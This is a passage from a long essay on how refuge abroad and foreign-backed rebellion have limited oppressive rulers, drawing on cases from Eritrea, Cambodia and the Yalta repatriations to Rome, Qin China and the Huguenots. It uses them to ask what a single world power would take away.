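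So the people of Warsaw had a rival power a few miles away that was already at war with their oppressor, and this still did not save them. Soviet troops took the ruins in January 1945. Poland was freed from the Nazis but spent the next four decades under a communist government that the Soviet Union imposed.

Syria's rebels had a more helpful neighbour in Turkey. By 2020 President Bashar al-Assad had recovered most of the country with help from Russia, Iran and Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia. His forces had surrounded rebel districts in Aleppo and around Damascus and starved them into surrender, and buses had taken many of the defeated fighters to Idlib, a province on the Turkish border. Turkey kept thousands of soldiers there, and in March 2020 it agreed a ceasefire with Russia that left much of the province in rebel hands.

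Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, an Islamist group that had grown out of al-Qaeda's Syrian branch, spent the next four years collecting taxes, training officers and building drones. Turkey listed the group as a terrorist organization, but Turkish soldiers stood in the way of any attempt to destroy it. On 27 November 2024 the group and its allies attacked. They took Aleppo within days and Damascus on 8 December, and Assad fled to Moscow.

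It's hard to imagine Assad falling without the Turkish border. He had defeated the rebels he could surround, while those with a protected strip of land survived long enough to try again. That sanctuary had existed for years without bringing him down, but by late 2024 Russia was busy fighting in Ukraine, Israel had badly weakened Hezbollah, and many of Assad's own soldiers would no longer fight for him. Outsiders helped to remove Assad, but others had kept him in power through a war that killed several hundred thousand people.

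Eritrea is the best example of rebels who won largely by their own efforts. Eritreans fought for independence from Ethiopia from 1961 to 1991, while first the United States and then the Soviet Union armed the Ethiopian government. Soviet help allowed Ethiopia to retake most of the towns in 1978. The Eritrean People's Liberation Front, by then the leading rebel group, retreated to the mountains around Nakfa, where it dug trenches and underground workshops and hospitals. It fought mostly with weapons captured from the Ethiopians. In 1988 it destroyed a large Ethiopian force at Afabet, and in May 1991 it took Asmara, Eritrea's capital.

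Even here outsiders played a part. Arab governments had supplied some of the earlier Eritrean fighters, and food and other goods came in through Sudan. As the war ended, the Soviet Union was cutting off arms to Ethiopia, and the Eritreans' allies, rebels from Ethiopia's Tigray region, were marching on Addis Ababa. The case shows that rebels can defeat a much larger army without a state sponsor of their own, but it took the Eritreans thirty years, during which most of their country remained within their enemy's reach. The victors then set up a one-party state that has never held a national election, and Eritreans have been fleeing it in large numbers.

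### When foreign armies remove the rulers

Some of the worst regimes of the twentieth century fell to invading armies. Germans who opposed Hitler never managed to remove him. A group of officers tried to kill him in July 1944 but failed. The Nazi regime ended in May 1945 because Soviet, American, British and other Allied armies had conquered Germany.

In Cambodia, the Khmer Rouge killed or starved between 1.5 and 2 million people in less than four years. Vietnam invaded in December 1978 and took the capital, Phnom Penh, two weeks later. In Uganda, Idi Amin's government killed perhaps as many as 300,000 people between 1971 and 1979. A small army of Ugandan exiles tried to overthrow him from Tanzania in 1972 but failed. In 1979 the Tanzanian army invaded with the exiles and captured Kampala, the capital.

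These rulers had all attacked other countries. Britain and France went to war when Germany invaded Poland. The Soviet Union joined only after Germany invaded it, and the United States only after Germany declared war on it. The Khmer Rouge had massacred Vietnamese villagers along the border, and Amin had tried to annex part of Tanzania. If these rulers had killed only their own people, their neighbours would probably have left them alone. During the 1994 genocide in Rwanda, the United Nations withdrew most of its peacekeepers, and a rebel army that exiles had built in Uganda ended the killing.

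Oppressed people can't count on a foreign army, and they have little influence over whether one comes. But for those who do get one, nothing else works nearly as fast. Vietnam stopped the mass slaughter in Cambodia in two weeks, and there was no sign that Cambodians could have stopped it themselves. Averages over hundreds of campaigns can hide this, because foreign intervention may rarely help overall and still be the only thing that helps when a government is killing people by the hundred thousand.

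### Foreign help for the other side

Foreign help can also keep a war going or keep an oppressor in power. *External support in armed conflicts* (Meier, Karlén and colleagues, 2023) presents data on outside support between 1975 and 2017, collected for the Uppsala Conflict Data Program, a Swedish research group that records wars. It reports that the number of outside supporters rose dramatically, that a growing share of interventions backed the government, and that sending troops had become the main form of help. In 2018 foreign troops were involved in 18 of the world's 50 conflicts within states. In 2019, the paper notes, the program recorded more such conflicts than in any other year since the Second World War.

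Chenoweth points out that the United States and the Soviet Union armed dozens of rebel groups during the Cold War, and that state support for such groups fell sharply after the Soviet Union broke up. Today, an outside power seems more likely to intervene on the ruler's side. In Bahrain in 2011, for example, a government backed by the United States crushed a peaceful movement against the monarchy.

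Research has found that civil wars tend to last longer and kill more people when foreign troops take part. Rebel sanctuaries abroad can also spread the fighting. Salehyan examined the major rebel groups active since 1990 and found that when they operated across borders, the most common result was a direct dispute between the states involved. Rwanda twice invaded the country now called the Democratic Republic of the Congo to attack Hutu rebels based there. The first invasion overthrew the dictator Mobutu Sese Seko. The second failed, drawing in armies from across Africa and causing millions of deaths.

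Sanctuary across a border can protect the perpetrators of atrocities as well as their victims. Khmer Rouge soldiers regrouped along the Thai border after Vietnam drove them out of Phnom Penh. China supplied them there, and they kept fighting into the 1990s.

This reply is strong, but longer wars are not always worse for the people living through them. A war without outside help may be short because the government quickly crushes its opponents and then does as it likes. Whether a longer war is worth it depends on the ruler. Ten years of fighting is probably worse than ten years under an ordinary corrupt autocrat, but it would almost certainly have been better than another ten years of the Khmer Rouge. Salehyan's findings about disputes between states also don't cover people whose government treated them less harshly because rebels were waiting across the border.

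Stephan and Chenoweth found that open military aid to a government had no detectable effect on the campaigns against it. This seems to conflict with the case of Syria, where Assad was losing ground until the Russian air force arrived in 2015. One possible explanation is that governments tend to ask for foreign help when they are already in trouble, so the aid could be saving some of them even though, on average, governments that receive it do no better than the rest.

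### How much of the credit belongs to outsiders

The same difficulty affects the evidence that foreign aid helps rebels. If sponsors prefer to back groups that already look strong, aided rebels will win more often even if the aid is useless, and the near-tripling in Stephan and Chenoweth's data will exaggerate the effect of aid.

But the error could also go the other way. *The Delegation of War to Rebel Organizations* describes how states often fund and shelter rebels as a substitute for attacking a rival directly. Such a sponsor may care more about keeping its enemy busy than about whether the rebels win. *The Enemy of My Enemy Deserves My Support* (Cunningham, Gleditsch and Salehyan, 2009) analyses both when states offer support and when rebels accept it, given the conditions that may be attached. A group that can arm itself has less reason to accept a sponsor's orders. If the strongest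 groups turn aid down, those that take it will be weaker on average, and the comparison will understate how much the aid helped them.

The end of the Cold War offers a rough test, because the superpowers stopped funding most of their rebel clients for reasons that had little to do with any one rebellion. If armed groups had depended heavily on that money, they should have done much worse afterwards. In their 2008 article, Stephan and Chenoweth found that, other things being equal, violent campaigns after 1991 were more likely to succeed than those before 1949. But Chenoweth's later figures show armed campaigns becoming less successful from the 1970s onward, well before the funding ended. Governments lost their sponsors too, as Ethiopia's did, so even a clear trend would be hard to interpret.

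Peaceful movements seem to depend less on foreign governments than armed ones do, but the data may understate their dependence. Stephan and Chenoweth counted only open material aid from states, leaving out diplomatic pressure, secret aid, and help from exile groups and campaigners. East Timor shows how much this could matter. Indonesia invaded in 1975, and by 1980 it had destroyed the armed resistance and nearly a third of the population. In the late 1980s the Timorese turned mainly to nonviolent protest, often timed for visits by foreign dignitaries. In November 1991 a British filmmaker recorded Indonesian soldiers shooting into a funeral procession, killing more than 200 people. The following year, the US Congress cut off funds for training Indonesian officers.

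Indonesia's dictator, Suharto, fell in 1998 after a largely nonviolent struggle by Indonesians, and his successor came under heavy international pressure to settle East Timor's status. Nearly 80% of Timorese voters chose independence in 1999. Militias backed by the Indonesian army then devastated the territory until an Australian-led force arrived. Stephan and Chenoweth correctly treat East Timor as a campaign that received no material aid from a foreign state, but the Timorese could hardly have won without foreign journalists, parliaments and, finally, soldiers.

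Outsiders deserve nearly all the credit for removing the Nazis and the Khmer Rouge, and most of it for removing Amin. In Syria, they deserve much of the credit for keeping the rebels alive, but less for the collapse of Assad's army. They deserve little credit in Eritrea, and at most some of the credit for the average armed victory, though the available data don't show how much. Soldiers and police may also refuse to shoot at their neighbours, as guardsmen might have done in Tennessee, and this can happen without a foreign sponsor. Such refusals seem to decide many peaceful campaigns. They have less effect on armed campaigns, perhaps because soldiers have more reason to shoot when rebels are trying to kill them.

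## Why would a world with one power centre weaken both protections at once?

Refugees need a country that will let them in, and rebels often need a neighbour that will hide or arm them. Both rely on a government that their own rulers do not control. A singleton would leave no such government anywhere. The argument that it would weaken both protections runs as follows:

1. People can escape a government by moving only if some place lies outside its reach.
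2. People find it easier to resist a government when outsiders supply sanctuary, weapons, money or an example to follow.
3. A singleton leaves nothing outside its reach.
4. So nobody can escape a singleton by moving, and people would find it harder to resist one.

The premise about escape is nearly true by definition, because exit means getting out of a ruler's reach. But people who flee also need somebody to admit them. In *The Origins of Totalitarianism* (1951), the political philosopher Hannah Arendt observed that people had been losing their homes throughout history, but Europe's refugees between the world wars had the new misfortune of being unable to find another. Organized states had divided up the whole Earth, so a person whom one state expelled and no other would accept had nowhere to live legally. Arendt called this "a problem not of space but of political organization". Someone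 whom every country turns away has already lost most of the chance of escape that a singleton would remove.

The premise about resistance is less certain. Outside help probably makes armed rebels more likely to win, but the evidence is shaky, and outsiders also prop up rulers. A singleton would have no foreign patron, but it would hardly need one, because it could send soldiers and money from the rest of the world against a revolt in one province. An ordinary dictator also has to keep some troops facing his neighbours, while a singleton could use all of its troops against rebels. With no foreign enemies, though, it might let its army shrink, which would help rebels. A singleton would probably still be harder to resist than today's states, but nobody can say how much harder without knowing how it would control its soldiers and police.

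A singleton by definition has no rival powers, so people cannot escape it by moving to a rival's territory. Its officials might still ignore a remote valley that cost more to govern than it was worth. Fugitives could live there until the officials found a reason to come for them.

A singleton therefore makes exit impossible by definition, but it only makes resistance harder. The subjects would still outnumber the rulers, and soldiers could still refuse to shoot. Ilya Somin, the legal scholar who warned that people could not vote with their feet against a world government, wrote in a 2008 post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy that the subjects of a bad world government would have "no recourse other than violent rebellion". Somin leaves out strikes and mass disobedience, which have succeeded more often than armed revolt.

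### How each protection supports the other

Without other countries to flee to, people would also find it harder to resist. Exiles often keep a resistance going, as Rwandans in Uganda did when they built the army that ended the 1994 genocide. A way out also makes resistance less dangerous, because rebels can plan to flee if they lose. And people who can credibly threaten to leave have more influence when they complain, at least with rulers who want to keep them. A hospital's managers will take their only surgeon's complaints more seriously if a hospital abroad has offered her a job. However, a singleton would keep at home the angry subjects who now emigrate, and their protests could partly make up for the loss of foreign help.

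### A worked example

To see how the losses combine, suppose we could measure the burden a government places on each of its subjects. If a neighbouring country imposes a burden of 30, and moving there adds the equivalent of another 20, people leave once their burden at home passes 50.

Suppose also that each participant in a revolt loses 15 whether or not it succeeds, and that it succeeds 30% of the time. Participants gain on average if 0.3 times the relief from victory is more than 15, which means the relief must exceed 50. If victory would lift the whole burden, the relief equals the burden, so a ruler who wants neither an exodus nor a revolt has to keep the burden at or below 50.

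Without the neighbour, nobody can leave, however heavy the burden gets. If a revolt without foreign bases and weapons succeeds only 10% of the time, it is worthwhile only when the relief exceeds 150 (15 ÷ 0.1), so the ruler can treat people three times as badly before they have reason to fight. If defeated rebels can no longer flee, the harm from taking part might rise from 15 to 30, which would raise the limit to 300.

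These results depend heavily on the assumed fall in the chance of success from 30% to 10%. If foreign help had mattered little and the chance fell only to 25%, the limit would rise to just 60. If foreigners had mainly been helping the ruler, rebels might do better without them, and the limit would drop below 50. The calculation also assumes that the rebels decide together. A person deciding alone might stay at home even when everybody would gain from a revolt, because in a large revolt her own participation would hardly improve the odds.

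For a farmer who has no savings and can't sell her land, moving might cost 200. She would leave only if the burden passed 230, and a revolt would be worthwhile long before that. So she wouldn't have emigrated anyway, and losing the neighbouring country harms her only indirectly, because rebels on her side lose their bases there and the ruler no longer has to govern well to keep his doctors and merchants.

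But an indirect loss can be as large as a direct one. In this example, the most that the ruler can safely impose on the farmer rises from 50 to 150, as it does for a doctor who could have left. Most people never emigrate, so most of the losses under a singleton would probably be indirect, although the evidence for the indirect benefits is weaker.

### Somin's case against a world state

Somin (2017), in *A Cosmopolitan Case Against World Government*, supports free trade and largely open borders and considers nationalism a great evil. He opposes world government because he values migration, and a global state would be almost impossible to escape. He describes three dangers, starting with the most likely and least serious.

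The most likely harm is that a world government would stifle competition. Governments now compete for investment, trade and productive workers, which gives them a reason to avoid excessive taxes and to copy policies that work elsewhere. A world government would have no competitor to lose business to or learn from. In his 2008 post, Somin added that a world government could organize a cartel among its member nations, much as central governments in federations often stop their provinces from competing.

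In a later version of the essay for the Cato Institute, his example of a cartel is the 15% minimum tax on multinational firms proposed by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. About 140 governments had endorsed it, but he expected it to fail unless an institution had the power to enforce it. The European Union, Britain and Japan have since introduced the tax anyway, but the United States has not. Readers who think low-tax countries mainly help the rich avoid paying their share may welcome the end of this kind of tax competition.

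Somin next warns of losing what he calls foot voting, or choosing a government by moving. One voter has almost no chance of changing the result of an election, so it is rational for her to learn little about politics. Someone choosing where to live determines the outcome herself, which gives her good reason to learn about her options. Somin therefore thinks the loss would matter even under a democratic world government, whose voters might support harmful policies out of ignorance. He accepts that a world government might give people more choice among regions by opening borders that nation states now keep shut, but notes that many governments also restrict movement inside their own territory.

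This part of Somin's case is strongest for people who can move. Today's borders are much less open than he would like, and until they open, many people have no option to emigrate that a world government could take away. His argument counts against present immigration controls as well as against a future world state.

The gravest and least likely danger is global despotism. Somin argues that rival free societies have been the greatest threat to the survival of totalitarian regimes. They can overthrow one by force, as they did in Nazi Germany, or set an example that makes its subjects restless, as the West did for the Soviet bloc. A global regime would face neither threat. He doesn't expect such a regime, but he thinks even a small risk of it should worry us.

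In the Cato Institute version he adds that a tyrannical world government would hold all the nuclear weapons, with nobody left to deter it, and might destroy a rebellious city as a warning to others. He thinks fear of foreign intervention now gives dictators some reason not to use weapons of mass destruction at home. That fear can't restrain them much, since Saddam Hussein and Assad both used chemical weapons against their own people. A world government would also have reason to send troops rather than bomb its own land and taxpayers, but it would have no foreign intervention to fear.

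### Could many states close the exits together?

Somin also argues that the world can solve its common problems without a single government, because a few major powers can agree on solutions. But powers that can agree to cut emissions can also agree to send back one another's dissidents, and the victors of the Second World War did something close to this.

At the Yalta Conference in February 1945, the United States and Britain each signed an agreement with the Soviet Union about the prisoners and civilians their armies were freeing from the Germans. Under the State Department's *Draft Reciprocal Agreement on Prisoners of War* (1945), the Western armies would send home Soviet citizens, and the Red Army would send home Americans and Britons. According to Dismukes's US Naval Postgraduate School thesis, *The Forced Repatriation of Soviet Citizens* (1996), neither agreement called for force, but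 both Western governments interpreted them as requiring it. P. J. Grigg, Britain's war secretary, thought that if the choice was between "hardship to our men and death to Russians", it was plain.

In June 1945, Robert Murphy, the United States political adviser for Germany, told the Secretary of State in a telegram that displaced people from Allied countries could go home or to any country that would accept them. The Allied command would consult the individual's wishes "in all cases except Soviet citizens".

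Between May and September 1945 the Western Allies handed over 2,034,000 people to the Soviet Union. Most were abroad because the Germans had taken them as prisoners of war or forced labourers, not because they were trying to escape Stalin. The University of Nottingham's *Repatriation* (2012), a briefing paper by historians, concludes that most wanted to rejoin their families. The Soviet secret police interrogated returning citizens in camps and then sent most of them home. They charged about 350,000 with collaboration or spying, which usually meant prison or forced labour. According to *Soviet repressions against former prisoners of war*, about 15% of the prisoners of war went to the secret police's labour camps, compared with 2% of the civilians.

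The Allies must therefore have sent back far fewer than two million people against their will. But Allied soldiers watched some prisoners jump from speeding trains and impale themselves on broken glass to avoid returning. These prisoners had reached territory that Stalin did not control, and the governments there handed them over to him anyway.

Arendt describes how escape routes closed in a similar way in the 1930s, without a treaty. If a prisoner escaped from a Nazi concentration camp to the Netherlands, she writes, the Dutch would put him in an internment camp. Police forces in several Western countries formed close links with the Gestapo on their own initiative, even where their governments were hostile to Germany. By then, Arendt argues, many people saw asylum as an anachronism "in conflict with the international rights of the state".

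The arrangement made at Yalta began to break down within a year. In December 1945 the United States stopped forcing ordinary Soviet citizens to return, but it still forced traitors, deserters and war criminals to go back. The American diplomat Elbridge Durbrow wrote in a *Memorandum of Conversation* that month that he had told a British colleague the agreement only obliged them to "facilitate" returns. The British government still wanted to send everyone back, by force if necessary.

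American officials also disputed who counted as a Soviet citizen. In a briefing paper for the 1945 Potsdam Conference, the State Department recommended that the United States keep refusing to return people from the Baltic countries against their will. The Soviet Union had annexed those countries, but the United States did not recognize their people as Soviet citizens. Joseph McNarney, the commanding general of United States forces in Europe, later reported that his repatriation boards had refused to return several hundred people. In some cases, the boards reasoned that people had not been citizens if the Soviet state had denied them the right to vote or bear arms.

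But American policy did not move steadily towards protecting refugees. A telegram from July 1946 (State Department, 1946) reports that American military authorities in Germany had approved a plan to return Hungarians, Romanians and Bulgarians by force. The plan would have affected about 20,000 people, and the sender thought it inconsistent with the position the United States was taking at the United Nations.

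Dismukes cites an estimate that 500,000 people evaded return to the Soviet Union, and she thinks American and British soldiers played the major part in their escape. Some guards deliberately ignored escapes. Officers delayed by repeatedly asking for clearer orders, and others forged papers to register prisoners as citizens of another country. She relied partly on second-hand accounts because the government records that might have settled the matter were still secret.

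Cooperating states can therefore block escape without a singleton, at least for one group and for a time. But they have to keep agreeing, and the Americans changed their minds once they had to enforce the policy. A singleton would not need anyone's agreement to recover a fugitive. Its soldiers might disobey, as some Allied soldiers did, but that would achieve less. A Ukrainian whom a guard let go in 1945 might start a new life in Munich or Toronto, while under a singleton he would have only a chance to hide.

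### When one power dominates but rivals remain

A hegemon is a state strong enough to get its way with most others but not to rule them all. People fleeing a hegemon still have somewhere to go, but many governments may be afraid to take them. In 1940 Germany dominated western Europe, and its armistice with France included a clause on extraditing German refugees. The United States offered asylum to refugees endangered by this clause, but, according to Arendt, they had to prove they had acted against the Nazi regime. Very few could, and they were not the people most at risk, since the Nazis persecuted most of their victims for who they were rather than for anything they had done.

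In the worked example, a hegemon would make leaving harder but not impossible. If it frightened nearby countries into turning refugees away, so that the hardship of reaching a safe country rose from 20 to 60, people would leave once their burden passed 90. If it also frightened some neighbours into closing rebel camps, and a revolt succeeded 20% of the time, revolt would be worthwhile once the relief exceeded 75. The hegemon could treat people worse than a ruler with strong neighbours could, but not as badly as a singleton could. A remaining rival might also grow stronger or become more willing to take refugees. If the last rival fell, leaving would become impossible.

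A hegemon may also be the main refuge from other oppressors, in which case people everywhere would suffer if it became a dictatorship. In a passage quoted in Printculture's *Spoken in 1945*, the German philosopher Karl Jaspers observed that other countries had been able to free Germany from the Nazis. He warned that if a dictatorship took over the English-speaking world from within, there would "no longer be an outside, nor a liberation". He also claimed that nobody can overthrow an established dictatorship from within, but Indonesians brought down Suharto in 1998 mainly by their own efforts.

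Jaspers must have meant that no free power strong enough to liberate anyone would remain, since the Soviet Union would still have been outside the dictatorship he feared. People fleeing one dictatorship may gain little by reaching another. But even an unfree rival can sometimes stop the worst cruelty, as communist Vietnam did in Cambodia.

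## What do the great empires show about life with nowhere to go?

No empire has ever ruled the whole world, so historians have no singleton to study. The nearest cases are empires that ruled most of the places where their subjects could have lived a tolerable life. In chapter 3 of *The Decline and Fall of the Roman Empire* (1776), the English historian Edward Gibbon wrote that once one man controlled the empire, "the world became a safe and dreary prison for his enemies". He argued that someone who angered a bad emperor could neither resist nor flee.

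### The emperor's enemies

Gibbon contrasted Rome with the Europe of his own day, whose many independent states had similar religions, languages and customs. He thought a tyrant there would be somewhat restrained by the example of other kings, the fear of criticism, the advice of his allies and the threat from his enemies. Anyone he persecuted could cross a nearby border, make a new career, complain freely and perhaps take revenge. The similarity between the countries also helped an exile earn a living and find people who would listen to him.

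A Roman senator who wanted to escape the emperor had nowhere to go. Beyond the frontiers lay sea, desert, hostile peoples whose languages he didn't speak, and minor kings who would gladly hand him over to please the emperor. To get that far, he would have to cross much of the empire, where official travellers could cover a hundred miles a day using relays of horses. Emperors therefore hardly needed to guard the people they banished. When Augustus banished the poet Ovid to Tomi, on the Black Sea, Ovid seems to have gone without an escort. Under Tiberius, a Roman knight tried to reach Parthia, the rival empire to the east, but got no further than the Straits of Sicily. Tiberius didn't bother to punish him, and Gibbon took this as a sign that the emperor saw no danger in the example.

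Gibbon was describing prominent men, who were easy to recognize and had much to lose by living among strangers. Poorer people could disappear more easily. Papyri from Roman Egypt record farmers who abandoned their villages to escape taxes, and officials who then made the remaining villagers pay the missing share.

Yet Gibbon also thought that people had never been happier than under the emperors who ruled the same empire from AD 96 to 180. When the harvest failed in one province, its neighbours could send food. Escape was no easier than under Tiberius, but few people needed it. Gibbon imagined these emperors worrying about what a worse successor would do with their power, and the next emperor, Commodus, was a murderous tyrant.

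### Romans who preferred the barbarians

Rome had rivals that sometimes protected its dissidents. In the sixth century, after the emperor Justinian stopped pagans from teaching, seven philosophers left for the court of the Persian king Khosrow. According to the historian Agathias, they disliked Persia and wanted to go home, so Khosrow included a clause in his peace treaty with the Romans that allowed the philosophers to return and live unharmed.

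Some Romans lived well among the peoples Gibbon's senator would have dreaded. In 449 a Roman named Priscus went on an embassy to Attila, king of the Huns. In a translation published by Macmillan, he describes meeting a well-dressed man in Hun clothes who greeted him in Greek. The man had been a merchant in a Roman frontier city until the Huns captured it and gave him to one of Attila's chiefs. He fought for the chief, bought his freedom with the spoils, married and stayed. He complained that Roman tax collectors made peace worse than war, that the rich went unpunished when they broke the law, and that nobody got a hearing in court without paying the judge. Priscus defended the empire at length. The man wept and agreed its laws were excellent, but said its officials were ruining it.

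Historians disagree about whether this merchant was real or a device for criticizing Rome. His refuge was also less secure than it looked, because Rome and the Huns had agreed to return each other's fugitives, much as the Allies did at Yalta. Maas (1995), in *Fugitives and ethnography in Priscus of Panium*, explains that the embassy had gone to discuss this exchange. Priscus reports that the Huns crucified two boys of their royal family whom the Romans had handed back under an earlier treaty.

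Around 440 the priest Salvian, in *On the Government of God* (translated 1930), wrote that Romans in Gaul, including educated people of good family, were fleeing to the Goths or to the Bagaudae to escape extortion by tax collectors and magistrates. They preferred to live "as free men, though in seeming captivity". He claimed that Romans already living under the Goths prayed never to return to Roman rule. Salvian had a motive to exaggerate, since he was trying to convince Christians that God was punishing their sins, and decent barbarians made the Romans look worse. But Paulinus of Pella, a Roman nobleman who lost his estates in the invasions, also recalled that some Goths had taken great care to protect the families they lodged with, and that a Goth later paid him for part of his old land.

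Salvian wondered why the poor taxpayers didn't all leave, and decided it was because they couldn't take their houses and fields with them. Instead they put themselves under the protection of rich landowners, who took most of their property in return. Some still owed tax on land they no longer held. Others became tenants on the great estates, where the owners treated them as slaves.

Gibbon retold Priscus's story in a later chapter. The story does not refute his account of the early emperors, because the western empire was breaking up by the fifth century. Goths, Vandals, Burgundians and Franks had set up kingdoms inside the old frontiers, according to an introduction to Salvian on CCEL, an online library of Christian texts. The Bagaudae were Roman peasants in revolt. Many of Salvian's refugees could therefore leave the empire's control without leaving its former territory, an option Ovid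 did not have.

### China before and after one emperor

In China, many states became one within a few years. During the Warring States period, from the fifth century BC to 221 BC, several large kingdoms fought for supremacy and their rulers competed for advisers. The philosopher Mencius told the kings of Wei and Qi what they were doing wrong, and moved on when they ignored him. Shang Yang, a minor official in Wei, took his ideas to Qin and helped to make it the strongest of the kingdoms. Rulers also wanted farmers, and *The Book of Lord Shang*, a collection of writings by Shang Yang and his followers, recommends offering land and a long exemption from military service to attract peasants from neighbouring kingdoms.

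Life in Qin was harsh despite this competition. To get soldiers and grain for its wars, Shang Yang registered households and punished neighbours for one another's crimes. Sima Qian, who wrote about a century after Qin fell, tells a story about Shang Yang's death that may be too neat to be true. In his account, Shang Yang himself had to flee when his patron died in 338 BC. An innkeeper refused him a room because Shang Yang's own laws forbade taking in guests without papers. Wei, which he had once attacked, also turned him away, and Qin's soldiers killed him.

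Qin conquered its last rival in 221 BC. Its chancellor, Li Si, had come from another kingdom, and in his youth he had talked the king of Qin out of expelling foreign advisers. In 213 BC he proposed burning most privately owned works of history and philosophy. Sima Qian writes that the emperor put more than 460 scholars to death the following year. Historians doubt some of this, because Sima Qian served the dynasty that replaced Qin and had reason to make Qin look bad. Still, a scholar who objected to the burning could no longer offer his services to a neighboring king, as Mencius had done.

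A subject could still hide. In 218 BC Zhang Liang, a nobleman from one of the conquered kingdoms, tried to assassinate the emperor, who then searched the whole country for him. Zhang changed his name, lived unnoticed in a provincial town for about ten years, and later helped found the next dynasty. The emperor had no photographs to circulate and few officials for the number of people they had to watch.

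### Where the Huguenots went

The reign of Louis XIV is a good test of Gibbon's claims about a divided Europe. In October 1685 Louis revoked the Edict of Nantes, which had given France's Protestants, the Huguenots, the right to worship. He also tried to stop them from leaving. *Immigration and the Diffusion of Technology* (Hornung, 2014) reports that the penalties included life imprisonment, slavery and death, but that roughly 200,000 people still fled. Most went to England, Ireland, the Netherlands, Switzerland and Protestant parts of Germany.

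Three weeks after the revocation, Frederick William of Brandenburg-Prussia invited the Huguenots in. He sympathized with them as a fellow Calvinist, and he also wanted taxpayers, soldiers and craftsmen. He offered abandoned houses, business loans and a fifteen-year exemption from most taxes, and stationed agents in cities such as Amsterdam and Frankfurt to send refugees to his territory. Between 16,000 and 20,000 came. But in February 1686 he began to refuse unskilled workers, so even the best-known refuge in Europe was soon closed to them.

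To see whether the policy worked, Hornung compared lists of where Huguenots were living in 1700 with records of all 750 Prussian textile manufactories in 1802. Textile productivity in 1802 was about 1.5% higher for each additional percentage point of Huguenots in a town's population in 1700. Because the refugees might have gone to towns that were already promising, Hornung also used each town's population losses in the Thirty Years' War (1618–48) to predict how many Huguenots it received, since Prussia's rulers sent them to refill emptied towns. He still found a positive effect, but this check is less reassuring because wartime losses were a weak predictor of settlement in most versions of the test. Many of the first Huguenot businesses failed when their subsidies ran out. Hornung thinks the lasting gain came from the skills that Huguenots taught Prussian apprentices, and Hornung (2019) again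 links Huguenots to more textile production within Berlin.

France seems to have lost by driving out the Huguenots. Diebolt and Huesler (2025), in *France's Economic Wound*, used Protestant baptism registers to measure how far Huguenot communities had shrunk by 1700. A decline of about 20% was associated with 5.8% lower industrial employment and 5.1% lower wages in 1839. Baptisms could also fall because parents converted, so the registers don't measure emigration alone, and many other things affected French industry between 1700 and 1839. Even if the estimate is right, a loss that builds up over 150 years is unlikely to deter a king.

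Strong neighbours, foreign critics and many enemies did not deter Louis either. These were all the restraints that Gibbon thought would soften a modern tyrant, but Louis went on persecuting Protestants until he died. Historians usually put the number of Huguenots in 1685 at 700,000 or more, so most of them stayed and had to convert or worship in secret. Those in the Cévennes mountains revolted in 1702, but little of the help that England and the Dutch promised reached them. French Protestants did not regain legal status until 1787.

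Gibbon was right about the benefits of exile for those who escaped. Huguenots found new careers in the trades they knew, and some got revenge. Marshal Schomberg, a Protestant who had commanded Louis's armies, died at the Battle of the Boyne in 1690, fighting alongside regiments of Huguenot refugees for Louis's enemy William III.

### Books that crossed borders

Writers could benefit from a foreign country without moving there. Galileo was under house arrest in Italy when a printer in Leiden, in the Dutch Republic, published his *Two New Sciences* in 1638. The English philosopher John Locke fled to the Netherlands in 1683 and lived for a time under a false name because the English government had asked the Dutch to hand him over. His *Letter Concerning Toleration* first appeared in Gouda. Pierre Bayle, a Huguenot teaching in Rotterdam, attacked Louis's persecution in books that readers smuggled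 into France. The French authorities couldn't reach him, but they arrested his brother Jacob, who died in prison in 1685.

Dutch tolerance also had limits. Adriaan Koerbagh, a doctor and lawyer who attacked Christian doctrine in plain Dutch, fled from Amsterdam to Culemborg and then to Leiden, where someone betrayed him for a reward. He died in an Amsterdam prison in 1669. Dutch magistrates cared less about what foreigners wrote in Latin or French, which few of their citizens could read.

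### Did division make Europe freer?

The historian Walter Scheidel argues in *Escape from Rome* (2019) that the Roman Empire's greatest benefit to Europe was that it fell and was never restored. At its height the empire ruled perhaps four-fifths of all Europeans, and no state since has ruled nearly as large a share. Later kings had to pay for wars against one another, so they needed money from parliaments and cities, which could ask for rights in return. No single ruler could impose a mistake on the whole continent. When the king of Portugal turned Columbus down, Columbus got his ships from Spain. In China, where conquerors repeatedly rebuilt a single empire, one court could end the great ocean voyages of the early fifteenth century.

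In *A Culture of Growth* (2016), the economic historian Joel Mokyr makes a narrower argument about ideas. Rulers and churches tried to suppress new ideas but rarely managed to act together, so a thinker in trouble could move or publish elsewhere. Mokyr thinks division alone would not have been enough. Scholars across Europe also wrote to one another and read the same books, so even an author in a small country had an audience large enough to be worth writing for. This is close to Gibbon's point that Europe's states were separate but alike. A scientist who fled to a refuge cut off from the rest of the world might survive but have nobody to discuss her work with.

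Rivalry between states also brought war. The Prussian towns in Hornung's data had lost on average 54% of their people during the Thirty Years' War, mostly to disease, which is why Frederick William had empty houses to give away. In China, according to Sima Qian, Qin killed 400,000 surrendered soldiers after a battle in 260 BC. That figure is probably far too high, but China's unification undoubtedly followed two centuries of slaughter. Europe's competing powers also used their new ships and guns against people elsewhere, who had no part in the bargain between kings and parliaments.

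Small states could be as cruel as large ones. The theologian Michael Servetus escaped from a Catholic prison in France in 1553, and Protestant Geneva burned him alive a few months later. Some of the worst witch hunts took place in tiny German territories such as Bamberg and Würzburg, where no higher authority was near enough to stop a zealous prince-bishop. A stronger empire might have saved more of the accused than fleeing across a border did. In eastern Europe, landlords tightened serfdom over several centuries even though the region had many rival states. Russia's law code of 1649 let owners reclaim runaway peasants however long ago they had fled.

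Other historians explain Europe's growth differently. Kenneth Pomeranz's *The Great Divergence* (2000) credits much of it to Britain's conveniently located coal and to land and resources taken from the Americas. India was also divided for long periods but had no industrial revolution, so division can't be enough to cause one. It is very hard to tell from one continent's history whether division was necessary. The case for refuge doesn't depend on the answer, because Locke and tens of thousands of weavers were safer with a border to cross.

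### Living beyond any state

Many Russian serfs who escaped went to the steppe and joined the Cossacks, who governed themselves, rather than looking for a kinder king. The political scientist James Scott argued in *The Art of Not Being Governed* (2009) that people in the uplands of Southeast Asia had done something similar for about two thousand years. He called the region Zomia, a name borrowed from the historian Willem van Schendel. It stretches from Vietnam to north-eastern India, takes in much of south-western China, and has around 100 million inhabitants.

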